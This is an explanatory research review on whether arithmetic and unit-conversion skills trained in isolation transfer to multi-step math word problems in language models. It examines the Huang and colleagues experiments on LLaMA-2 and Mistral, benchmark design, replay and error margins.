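# Whether atomic skills learned in isolation transfer to multi-step reasoning in language models, and how to test for it

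## What atomic skills are and why their transfer is in doubt

In research on language models, an atomic skill is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers or converting metres to kilometres, that researchers can train and test on its own. A combined task needs several such operations in sequence. The usual example is a math word problem, such as finding how many kilometres James runs in a week if he runs 3 sprints of 43.5 metres, 4 times a week.

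The solution is 3 × 4 = 12 sprints, then 12 × 43.5 = 522 metres, which is 0.522 kilometres. The first two steps are multiplications and the last is a unit conversion. The rest is planning, which means seeing that one has to multiply sprints per session by sessions per week, multiply the result by the length of a sprint, and give the answer in kilometres although the text uses metres. *Laying the Foundation First?* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) pairs this problem with an easier version that has sprints of 43 metres and an answer in metres. The hard version needs almost the same plan as the easy one, but its multiplication is harder and it adds a conversion.

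Skill transfer is the use of a separately trained atomic skill in a combined task. Suppose a researcher trains a model on thousands of bare multiplications until it rarely makes a mistake, and then gives it the sprint problem. If the model now multiplies better in that problem too, without having seen the new way of multiplying in any word problem, the transfer is spontaneous. If it improves only after training on such word problems, the transfer is induced. Huang and colleagues, who posed the question in this form, found that arithmetic and unit conversion did not transfer spontaneously, but they could induce the transfer.

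### Models, training and prompts

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which adapts the model to a task by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples come with answers, and the model learns to reproduce them. Skill training is supervised fine-tuning on examples of an atomic skill alone, sometimes with a few old word problems mixed in. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In mathematics, an attempt can count as successful if its final answer is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this variant as reinforcement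 learning with verifiable rewards.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) distinguishes zero-shot prompting, where the model gets an instruction but no demonstrations, from few-shot prompting, where the prompt also contains solved examples (typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments). Neither method changes the model's weights. The difference matters for testing skill transfer because a solved example may show the model the same use of the skill that the experimenter hopes it will produce unaided.

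A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K when the prompt included eight word problems with written-out solutions. GSM8K, the standard benchmark in this field, consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which released the benchmark, also reported a benefit from written steps. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its solution and 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the answer directly.

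GSM8K was hard in 2021 but is not hard for leading systems now. Bengio and colleagues record that some of these systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Skill transfer still matters for how models are trained. A short program can generate any number of multiplications and unit conversions, while people need time to write good word problems with good solutions. If practice on the component skills improved multi-step reasoning, a developer could build much of a model's ability from program-generated exercises. Small models are a reasonable place to test this because an experimenter can control their training.

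### Why one would expect transfer

The solution to the sprint problem contains the text "12 × 43.5 = 522", as would a multiplication exercise. Huang and colleagues expect transfer because of this overlap. A written solution consists largely of segments that each use an atomic skill, so a model that gets the segments right should solve more problems. In their example, a model reasons correctly about a length of ribbon but then writes 12 × 37 = 448 instead of 444, which makes everything after it wrong.

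The gain could be large, because errors compound. Let r be the chance that the plan is right, p the chance that any one calculation is right, and k the number of calculations. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

r × pᵏ.

The sprint problem has three calculations. A model that always plans correctly (r = 1) and gets each calculation right 80% of the time would solve about 51% of such problems. If it got each calculation right 95% of the time, it would solve 86%. For problems with eight calculations, the same improvement would raise the share solved from 17% to 66%. Real errors are surely not independent, and better arithmetic cannot raise overall accuracy above r, but these figures show why reducing errors in simple operations seemed worthwhile.

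Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers to GSM8K problems from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. In 46% of them, the chain of thought was almost right apart from a calculation error, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step. In the other 54%, it reflected a misunderstanding of the problem or was incoherent. Better calculation could therefore have fixed fewer than 46% of the answers, since that group includes those with missing steps. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 answers by one old model.

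Their control experiments add some indirect support. When the model was prompted to write a row of dots instead of reasoning, or to write its reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no chain of thought. The answer apparently depends on the steps before it, so correcting a step should affect the answer. Writing only an equation helped little on GSM8K, although it did help on problems of one or two steps. Turning a longer story into the right equation is evidently a separate difficulty that practice in arithmetic does not address.

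Cobbe and colleagues also found frequent calculation errors, in both large and small models, and trained their models to use a calculator for arithmetic. This does not improve a model's own arithmetic, but the calculator works within the solution, at the point where the error would occur. Training the skill in isolation cannot guarantee that the model will calculate correctly at that point.

### Why it might not happen

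The formula above assumes that the p measured on bare multiplications also holds inside a word problem. It may not, because fine-tuning teaches a model what text should follow what prompt. An exercise might teach it to follow "12 × 43.5" with a careful expansion, 12 × 40 + 12 × 3 + 12 × 0.5, and only then the product. The word problems it has seen, however, usually put the product straight after the equals sign. The model would then have two ways of multiplying, each tied to its own kind of prompt, and neither set of examples would train it to use the expansion in a word problem about sprints.

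Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, describe the difficulty in terms of probability. To answer a question that needs two skills, a model has to give substantial probability to one skill's chain of thought followed by the other's, but it has been trained on only one chain at a time. They observed that such models typically reproduce one of the learned patterns and leave out the other. In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on both finding the next letter of the alphabet and a multiplication involving the number computers use to encode a letter. On questions that needed both skills, it scored 3.6%, and none of its responses contained both patterns. But with a different pair, joining letters and finding the next letter, two thirds of the responses contained both patterns and the model scored 60.9%.

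Brown and colleagues warned in 2020 that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples may do poorly outside it, so that its benchmark scores exaggerate its ability at the underlying task. More recently, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models that practised basic skills on formally stated problems about data structures, such as building a search tree, and then faced problems of the same kind in realistic prose. They did only modestly better than the untrained model. This fits the idea that a skill works only with the kind of prompt it was learned on, but doesn't establish it, because the prose versions also require the model to work out which formal problem the story contains, and a model could fail at that even if its skill transfers.

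*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) goes further and calls atomic knowledge "necessary but not sufficient". It argues that a model must train on some combinations of its skills before it can combine them in new and deeper ways. If that is true in general, training on isolated skills will never be enough by itself.

### Three questions about a wrong answer

A model that still gets the sprint problem wrong after skill training may have failed for several reasons, and you can't tell which from the score. It helps to ask separately whether the model has the skill, whether it uses the skill in the combined task, and whether the skill works on the inputs that arise there.

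The easiest question to settle is whether the model has the skill at all. A tester can ask it for 12 × 43.5 and, separately, for 522 metres in kilometres. If it fails one of these, there is no skill to transfer, and the remedy is more or better training on that skill.

Testing whether a model uses a skill requires evidence from the combined task itself. In the letter experiment by Yin and colleagues, the model that scored 3.6% had learned both skills in one round of training. When they instead trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each skill and merged the two by adding up the changes to their weights, the merged model scored 70.4% on the same questions, with the same amount of training data. The exercises therefore contained enough to solve most of the problems. The first model probably had what it needed but did not use it, so more of the same exercises probably would not have helped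 much.

The inputs to a skill are easy to overlook because a combined task produces some of them along the way. In one of Huang and colleagues' test problems, John drinks 671 glasses of milk, each of 668 ounces, at 949 calories an ounce. Every number in the question has three digits, but the first multiplication gives 448,228 ounces, so the next one is 448,228 × 949. A model that multiplies three-digit numbers flawlessly can apply that skill at the right step, in the right way, and still get this wrong because it hasn't practiced on longer numbers.

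All of this assumes that the model has a correct plan. A model that multiplies the wrong quantities has made a planning error, and a careful test has to separate such errors from failures of skill.

### The older problem of compositional generalization

Researchers had studied a related question for years under the name of compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands that a network must translate into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained networks on "jump" only by itself and on other verbs both alone and in combinations such as "run twice", then tested them on every combination containing "jump". The best network got 1.2% right, even though "jump" made up about a tenth of its training. When they held out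 combinations of "turn left" instead, the best score was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni suggest this is because the action of turning left also occurs within other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen it in use. Adding eight "jump" combinations to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved closer to natural language with a grammar that generates simple English sentences, which a network must translate into logical formulas. "Hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test. Networks scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on the new combinations. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because *ReCOGS* (2023) traces much of the difficulty to details of COGS's logical notation that have little to do with meaning.

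In both benchmarks, the training and test sentences come from the same artificial language (in COGS, a small fragment of English generated by rules), the parts and wholes use the same notation, and the network is trained from scratch. Skill transfer, by contrast, requires a model already trained on a large amount of text to apply what it learns from one dataset to another with a different format.

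The network tested on "jump twice" has never combined "jump" with anything. A language model, by contrast, has already multiplied in many word problems, though not very well. For the skill to transfer, a better method learned in isolation has to replace the one the model already uses in those problems.

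## Training arithmetic and unit conversion apart from word problems

Huang and colleagues designed their experiment so that such a replacement would be visible in the model's answers. They taught their models to write out every partial product, which GSM8K solutions do not do. If a model writes out the partial products when it answers a word problem, it very probably learned to do so from the exercises.

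### Generating the arithmetic exercises

A short program generates the arithmetic exercises, picking four settings at random for each: the number of operations (two to five), the number of significant digits (one to eight), the kind of values (integers, decimals or a mixture) and the type of operation. The types are addition and subtraction, simple multiplication, complex multiplication and simple division. A multiplication is simple if its second number has one significant digit, as in 12 × 40 or 12 × 0.01.

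The program starts with one number and repeatedly appends an operator and another number until the expression is long enough. To write the answer, it evaluates a multiplication or division, or the first operation if there is none, and puts the result back into the expression. It repeats this until one number remains. For 5494 + 26.8 + 1.34, it writes 5520.8 + 1.34 and then 5522.14. The published examples also include single operations, such as 12 × 43.5, so anyone repeating the work should probably generate those too.

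Additions, subtractions, simple multiplications and simple divisions get their result directly. Complex multiplications get a chain of thought that splits the second number into its digits. For 12 × 43.5, the steps are:

- Split the second number: 43.5 = 40 + 3 + 0.5.
- Expand the product: 12 × 40 + 12 × 3 + 12 × 0.5.
- Work out each part: 480 + 36 + 6.
- Add the first two terms and copy the rest: 516 + 6.
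- Add again: 522.

Each of the three products is a simple multiplication, so the long calculation uses only operations that the model also practises by themselves.

### Why multiplication needs written steps

Digit splitting comes from *Goat* (2023), in which Liu and Low fine-tuned Meta's open model LLaMA on a range of arithmetic tasks to see which it could learn to answer directly. The model learned to add and subtract long numbers and to multiply a long number by a single digit, but not to multiply two long numbers. Even for two-digit multiplication, with every possible pair in the training data, it needed nearly ten passes through the data to reach about 90% accuracy. With the steps written out, it did about as well after one pass.

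*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) sets out what makes the direct answer hard. Number the digits of the two factors, a and b, from the right, starting at 0. Digit k of the product is then cₖ, where

sₖ = the sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k,

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10,

and rₖ, the carry to the next digit, is (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10 rounded down. There is no carry into digit 0. For 12 × 435, which is the example above without its decimal point, this gives:

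| Digit k | Products of digits | With carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The product is 5220. A model that answers directly writes from left to right, so it must write the 5 first. But that digit depends, through the carries, on all six products of digits, and the model has written down none of them.

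Adding up the partial products needs the same care. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a network with about 10.6 million parameters learned to form the partial products correctly but had to add as many as nine of them in one step. It scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. Splitting a product only helps if the model can add up the parts, though a model with 7 billion parameters could surely manage longer sums. A later paper, *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026), divides the task further and trains single-digit products, the addition of carries, and the extraction and joining of digits as separate subtasks.

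Huang and colleagues' version differs from Liu and Low's original in two ways. Liu and Low split the smaller number to keep the sum short, which for 12 × 43.5 would give two terms (435 + 87) instead of three. They also put each calculation into one of several hundred differently worded instructions, so their model had to find the expression in a sentence before calculating. Huang and colleagues' exercises start from the bare expression, so they give no practice in finding a calculation in prose, which is part of solving a word problem.

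### Generating the unit conversions

The conversions come from DimUnitKB, a database of 1,778 units described in *Enhancing Quantitative Reasoning Skills of Large Language Models through Dimension Perception* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built it mainly from an existing English catalogue of units. Each entry records what kind of quantity the unit measures and its value in a standard unit. For the exercises, the researchers kept the seven kinds of quantity they found in word problems: length, time, speed, mass, volume, area and power.

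The program picks one of these kinds, draws two of its units at random and divides the first unit's standard value by the second's. A metre has the value 1 and a kilometre 1,000, so the ratio is 0.001 and 522 metres are 0.522 kilometres. The exercise is a plain sentence stating the result, for example that 3 hours equal 10,800 seconds or that 72 kilometres per hour equal 20 metres per second. (A single ratio would not be enough for temperature, because the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have different zero points.)

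Unit conversion also depends on arithmetic here, because the model has to recall the ratio and multiply by it in one step, without a chain of thought. A wrong conversion may therefore be a failure of either knowledge or arithmetic.

### Mixing in old word problems

A model that trains only on exercises may lose its ability to solve word problems, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, demonstrated it with a network of 2 million parameters that learned four small tasks one after another: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks, which the network itself had generated, it forgot nothing. They write the quantity that training should minimize as

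L = L(new task) + λ × L(replay),

where each L on the right measures how badly the model predicts the examples in question and λ sets how much the old ones count.

Huang and colleagues use a simpler form of replay, mixing some word problems from the original training set into the exercises. The proportion plays roughly the same role as λ. They tried several mixtures and found that with a larger share of exercises, the model got better at the skills and worse at word problems. They settled on a ratio of 10 for arithmetic and 1 for unit conversion, which presumably means ten exercises per word problem for arithmetic and equal numbers for unit conversion. If so, word problems make up about 9% of the arithmetic mixture.

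The right ratio must be found by trial and error. *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off between forgetting the old task and under-learning the new one. It tests ratios from 0.25 to 4, well below the 10 needed for arithmetic here.

The replayed problems have their ordinary solutions. In the solution to the easier sprint problem, James sprints 3 × 4 = 12 times and so runs 12 × 43 = 516 metres. Cobbe and colleagues instructed the people who wrote the GSM8K solutions to explain their work as fully as they could, but the writers still gave each calculation in a single step. Solutions that involve a change of units usually don't show the conversion.

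This makes the probe a stricter test than it may seem. Replay preserves the model's planning, as intended, but it also reinforces the one-step multiplication that the new skill would have to replace. Huang and colleagues also put the word problems in a standard instruction template and used no template for the exercises, so the prompts distinguish the two. If the skill fails to appear in word problems, the training may have taught the model not to use it there. A repeat of the experiment could check this by excluding the calculations in the replayed solutions from the training objective, so that replay would reinforce only the planning.

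### Making the test harder

GSM8K itself was a poor place to look for better arithmetic, because its numbers are short. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that 94.9% of them are below 1,000. A model that has just learned to multiply long numbers would seldom need to. Huang and colleagues show the consequence by sorting the accuracy of LLaMA-2, the successor to LLaMA, by the operations involved:

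| Test set | Number of operations | Addition and subtraction only | With multiplication | All operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GSM8K | 2 | 43.1% | 44.2% | 34.9% |
| Original GSM8K | 3 | 22.7% | 35.0% | 14.3% |
| Longer numbers | 2 | 31.9% | 15.2% | 5.3% |
| Longer numbers | 3 | 21.5% | 8.0% | 2.6% |

On the original problems, the model is no less accurate when a problem requires multiplication, and among three-operation problems, it does better on those that include multiplication. Since multiplication isn't what makes these problems hard, improving the model's multiplication could hardly raise the score. With longer numbers, the model does worse on multiplication than on addition, as expected.

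To lengthen the numbers, a program first collects those in the question and works out from the solution how each intermediate result depends on them. It then picks a maximum number of digits, draws new random numbers up to that length and recalculates everything. One of the resulting problems has a raspberry bush with 911 clusters of 637 berries each, plus 797 single ones. The plan is still to multiply and then add, but the answer is now 580,307 + 797 = 581,104. *PAL* (2022) describes an earlier set of this kind, whose answers came from rerunning each problem's program with larger values.

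Random numbers can make a word problem nonsensical, for instance by splitting five people evenly between two rooms. Shrestha and colleagues therefore left out problems whose solutions involve division or fractions, and made sure that no result became negative. They also enlarged only one number in each multiplication to keep the answers manageable. Huang and colleagues' published algorithm has no such safeguards. The milk problem in their harder set can still be solved, although its glasses hold an unrealistic 668 ounces. Some of the other problems may not be solvable.

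Longer numbers can increase errors of logic as well as errors of arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues separated errors of logic from errors in calculating or copying numbers, and their models included Mistral 7B, which Huang and colleagues also used. When they replaced numbers with others of the same length, 9.3% of Mistral 7B's answers had only calculation or copying errors and 33.3% had errors of logic. With numbers between 100 and 1,000, the shares rose to 25.1% and 37.5%. Most of the increase was therefore in arithmetic, but about a fifth was in errors of logic, which arithmetic training can't fix, even though the logic of the problems had not changed.

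Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that varies the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. 25 models had seemed to do consistently worse on it than on the original problems, but the change was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models they retested. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the old ones, and this alone explained half of those eight cases. Huang and colleagues lengthened the numbers on purpose, so the larger numbers are not a flaw in their test, but their results also need to be checked for significance.

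Newer models still have some trouble when the numbers in a problem change. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, made small changes to the numbers in GSM8K problems, recalculated the answers automatically and filtered out doubtful cases. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 and GPT-OSS (120B) fell by 12 to 26 points. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the altered problems all came from ones that a model had originally solved, some perhaps by luck, so its accuracy could only fall.

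### The unit problems

Only 61 of the 1,319 problems in the original test set need a unit conversion, and these use just three units of length and five of mass. To add conversions and units, Huang and colleagues change the unit required for the answer to another of the same kind and convert the answer to match. They had used the same method in 2023 on a problem about diluting a pesticide, where an answer of 450 kilograms of water became 0.45 tons. The harder set has 116 problems that need a conversion, with ten units of length and thirteen of mass.

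Before any further training, LLaMA-2 solved 21.3% of the 61 original problems and 1.7% of the 116 harder ones, while Mistral solved 47.5% and 13.8%. Both models clearly have room to improve, but the harder set has too few problems for small gains to mean much. LLaMA-2's 1.7% is two problems, and a score of 10% would have a margin of error of about five points either way. Elsewhere, the paper gives Mistral's starting score on the harder set as 11.2%, which is three problems fewer.

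Simple conversions are now easy for most models. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) restated quantities in short generated problems in smaller units, such as 200 centimetres for 2 metres, but kept the answer's unit the same. On 1,000 pairs of original and restated problems, the Qwen3.5 models lost no accuracy and GPT-OSS-20B lost 2.6 points. But Mistral Small 4's accuracy dropped from 98.0% to 69.9%, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten.

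### Models and training conditions

The experiment uses two open models with 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 from Meta and Mistral from the French company Mistral AI. Huang and colleagues tested each under five conditions:

| Condition | Further training |
|---|---|
| Vanilla | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary word problems |
| Skill training | Exercises with replayed word problems |
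| Applied learning | Word problems rewritten to show the skills step by step |
| Hierarchical curriculum learning | Skill training, then applied learning |

The relevant test of spontaneous transfer compares skill training with supervised fine-tuning. Comparing skill training with the vanilla model would be misleading, because the replayed problems alone could teach the model how GSM8K solutions usually go. For induced transfer, comparing the last two conditions shows whether the exercises add anything once a model has seen the skills used in word problems. Huang and colleagues trained each skill separately and then both together.

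Training ran for eight passes through the data, in batches of 32 examples. The tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. Each problem therefore gets one answer, with no variation from random sampling, though retraining the model might still give a different score.

They ran every test both zero-shot and few-shot. The solved examples in the few-shot prompts came from the applied-learning data, so only the zero-shot results can count as evidence of spontaneous transfer.

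## The two signs of transfer: higher scores and step-by-step answers

A model that uses its new way of multiplying in word problems should get more of them right, and its solutions should look different. Huang and colleagues look for both signs, either of which can occur without the other. Metric improvement is a rise in the share of word problems the model solves. Response integration means that the model's answers to word problems use the exercises' step-by-step format. For 12 × 43.5, the model would write 480 + 36 + 6 before 522, whereas a GSM8K solution gives 522 directly.

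### A higher score without the new steps

Developers want higher scores, but scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the skill. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, separately on nine datasets and tested each version on GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 9.78% of the problems. After fine-tuning on Goat, the arithmetic data from which Huang and colleagues took their digit splitting, it solved 13.42%.

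Training on other kinds of data also raised the score, to 14.59% with customer reviews labelled by sentiment and to 19.18% with programming tasks, so the gain from arithmetic training may not be transfer to word problems. The difference between the arithmetic and review scores is small enough to be chance, and reviews can't have taught the model to multiply. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the length of the training answers matters, since the programming answers are closer in length to GSM8K solutions than Goat's short answers are.

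Huang and colleagues' baseline, a model given ordinary supervised fine-tuning, helps rule out such causes, but the comparison may be slightly uneven. The baseline was trained on the GSM8K training set, while the skill-trained model's exercises included only some of those problems. If the skill-trained model had less practice in planning, its score could understate any improvement in its arithmetic.

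Models can also answer correctly without the trained steps. Yin and colleagues counted how often each trained format appeared in their models' answers. On a task that combined joining letters with multiplying letter codes, a model with ordinary training on the two skills scored 72.1%, although only 32.1% of its answers contained both formats. At least 40% of all its answers were therefore correct but lacked one of the formats, nearly always the multiplication one. A second model, trained to combine the skills, used both formats in 81.3% of its answers but scored only 74.3%. The count relied on matching templates, so it may have missed steps that were worded differently, but scores clearly did not rise in line with use of the formats.

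### The new steps without a higher score

Step-by-step answers, or response integration, are more specific evidence than higher scores, because a model that writes out partial products when solving a word problem almost certainly learned to do so from the exercises. The model may still get the numbers wrong.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that a model can learn to write long step-by-step answers without scoring higher. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions in which another model checks its work and backtracks, and its average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then deleted two thirds of the reasoning steps from the solutions and trained the original model on what was left. It still learned the style, writing about nine times as much as before and using words such as "wait"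 45 times as often, but its average score was 53.5%, slightly below its score before training.

In another version, Li and colleagues replaced 70% of the digits in the solutions with random ones, and a model trained on them still averaged 62.0%. It evidently learned how to lay out a solution from these examples and relied on what it already knew to do the arithmetic. A model could likewise learn to lay out partial products without learning to calculate them.

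Response integration is also visible in only two operations: complex multiplication, and unit conversion if the model adds a sentence such as "522 meters is equal to 0.522 kilometers". The other operations have no written steps to look for, so if the model gets better at addition in word problems, its answers will look the same as before except that the sums are right.

### What skill training changed

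The exercises did improve the skills. Huang and colleagues tested arithmetic alone before and after skill training, apparently on LLaMA-2:

| Exercise | Untrained model | After skill training |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.84% | 97.54% |
| Simple multiplication | 51.65% | 95.75% |
| Complex multiplication | 22.91% | 93.45% |
| Simple division | 70.67% | 78.19% |

The scores on word problems changed far less. These are the zero-shot results for models that trained on one skill at a time:

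| Model and skill | Test set | Supervised fine-tuning | Skill training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, arithmetic | Original GSM8K | 38.67% | 35.78% |
| LLaMA-2, arithmetic | Longer numbers | 13.60% | 13.76% |
| Mistral, arithmetic | Original GSM8K | 55.72% | 55.72% |
| Mistral, arithmetic | Longer numbers | 20.41% | 22.45% |
| LLaMA-2, units | Original GSM8K | 38.67% | 37.22% |
| LLaMA-2, units | More conversions | 6.03% | 8.62% |
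| Mistral, units | Original GSM8K | 55.72% | 57.16% |
| Mistral, units | More conversions | 21.55% | 25.00% |

The step-by-step format did not appear either. In a problem about a salesman who sells 31 pairs of shoes at $25 a pair, the skill-trained model correctly writes 31 × 25 = 775, but in one step instead of using the method it practised. Huang and colleagues conclude from the scores and the format that atomic skills cannot transfer spontaneously.

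Huang and colleagues give examples as evidence on format, but no count like the one by Yin and colleagues. They print four answers from skill-trained models, none of which contains partial products. If half of a model's answers did contain them, four answers picked at random would still all lack them about 6% of the time, and Huang and colleagues presumably picked these four to illustrate the point. A short program could search all the answers for products followed by a sum of partial products.

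Three of the four answers contain wrong multiplications, such as 911 × 637 = 545,702 in the raspberry problem, where the correct product is 580,307. More surprisingly, both additions in these three answers are also wrong, although skill training had raised accuracy on addition and subtraction exercises to 97.54%. In the raspberry problem, the model writes 545,702 + 797 = 553,699 instead of 546,499. In a problem about a teacher's pay, it writes 17,100 + 800,800 = 802,900 instead of 817,900. The model did not have to change its format to add correctly here. Two errors in hand-picked answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that the format may not be the only obstacle.

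### How large a gain the tests could have missed

Huang and colleagues give no margins of error, but one can estimate them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the problems in a test as a random draw from all the problems of that kind. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large.

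On the 116 harder unit problems, LLaMA-2 went from 7 correct answers (6.03%) to 10 (8.62%), and Mistral went from 25 (21.55%) to 29 (25.00%). The formula itself is unreliable with this few questions. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which does not shrink to zero width when a score is close to 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 3.0% to 11.9% for 7 correct answers out of 116 and from 4.8% to 15.1% for 10, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

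For arithmetic, we have to infer the number of problems from the scores. Nearly all the published scores on the harder set match a whole number of correct answers out of 588. For example, 13.60% is 80 correct answers, 20.41% is 120 and 22.45% is 132. LLaMA-2's 13.76% is closest to 81. If the set does have 588 problems, LLaMA-2 got one more correct answer after skill training, and the margin of error around 13.60% is about 2.8 percentage points.

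The margin for the difference between two models depends on how often they disagree. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because two models tend to find the same problems hard. Let b be the number of problems that only the skill-trained model solves and c the number that only the baseline solves. The standard error of the difference in their scores is then approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

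The margin would be 1.5 points with b = 11 and c = 10, but 3.0 points with b = 41 and c = 40, even though the scores would be the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues don't report b and c, but the margin can be estimated without them using a rule of thumb. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score.

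By this rule, LLaMA-2's gain of 0.16 points has a margin of 2.8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 2.9. Mistral's gain of 2.0 points in arithmetic has a margin of 3.3, and its gain of 3.4 points in unit conversion has a margin of 7.5. These margins don't include the variation that would come from retraining the models.

A large gain from skill training alone would have been obvious. When LLaMA-2 had applied learning after skill training, its score on the longer numbers rose to 28.06%, over 14 points above the baseline. The top of the estimated range for skill training alone is only about a fifth of that gain. But a small gain is quite possible. Including the models trained on both skills together, the skill-trained models scored higher than the baselines in all eight zero-shot comparisons on the harder sets. If each comparison were an independent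 coin toss, this would happen once in 256 times. The comparisons are not independent, because they share test problems and baseline models, but their agreement is still some evidence of a gain.

The paper probably misprints the scores behind its biggest zero-shot gain. It lists LLaMA-2, after training on both skills, at 13.79% for arithmetic and 14.45% for units. These scores are probably swapped. No whole number of correct answers out of the 116 unit problems gives 14.45%, since 16 gives 13.79% and 17 gives 14.66%, but 85 out of the 588 arithmetic problems gives 14.46%. If the scores are swapped, the model solved 16 unit problems and the baseline solved 7. That difference of nine is about the most that chance would explain if the two scores are treated as coming from separate tests, and somewhat more than it would explain by Wang's rule.

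The only other gain as large came in the few-shot test, where the prompt includes solved examples. Mistral got 33 unit problems right after training on conversions, compared with 24 for its baseline. Neither gain was stable. In the same few-shot test, LLaMA-2 trained on both skills solved 8 unit problems, the same as its baseline, and Mistral trained on both solved 22, two fewer than its baseline. Among 16 comparisons on the harder sets, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

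LLaMA-2's score on the original GSM8K fell from 38.67% to 35.78%, a loss of 38 problems out of 1,319. That drop of 2.9 points is slightly more than the margin of 2.6. Multiplication is seldom the hard part of those problems, so the model probably became somewhat worse at planning. If its planning suffered in the same proportion on the problems with longer numbers, its score there should have dropped from 13.60% to about 12.6%. It was 13.76%, so better arithmetic may have added a little over one point, offsetting the loss. This estimate is rough, but it fits the results for Mistral, which lost nothing on the original problems and gained two points on the longer numbers.

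"Cannot" is too strong for these figures, which show that a 70-point rise in complex multiplication changed word-problem scores by at most a few points.

### Whether replay suppressed the new format

Replay may partly explain the absence of partial products, because it kept reinforcing one-step multiplication in word problems. This explanation is inferred from the experiment's design, and Huang and colleagues did not test it. A model that fitted the training mixture perfectly would write 31 × 25 = 775 in a word problem, and Huang and colleagues would count that as a failure to transfer, even though the model had learned exactly what was in its examples.

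The same format might well not have appeared without replay. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy trained the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics questions whose final answers were in a box, then asked it about other topics, such as gift ideas or technical instructions. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers, even though no training example had taught it to leave answers outside mathematics unboxed. When each training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate outside mathematics rose to 94.5%.

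The model was evidently able to box any answer but mostly did so only for the kind of question it had trained on. Similarly, a skill-trained model that multiplies in one step in a word problem may still be able to write out the partial products. The analogy is loose, because boxing is a far simpler habit than long multiplication. But it suggests an easy experiment, in which the exercises would state the general rule (for instance, that one always splits the second number before multiplying) and still contain no word problems in the new format. The experiment would need a control with a neutral sentence, because replacing the reason with an irrelevant sentence also raised the boxing rate, to 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain.

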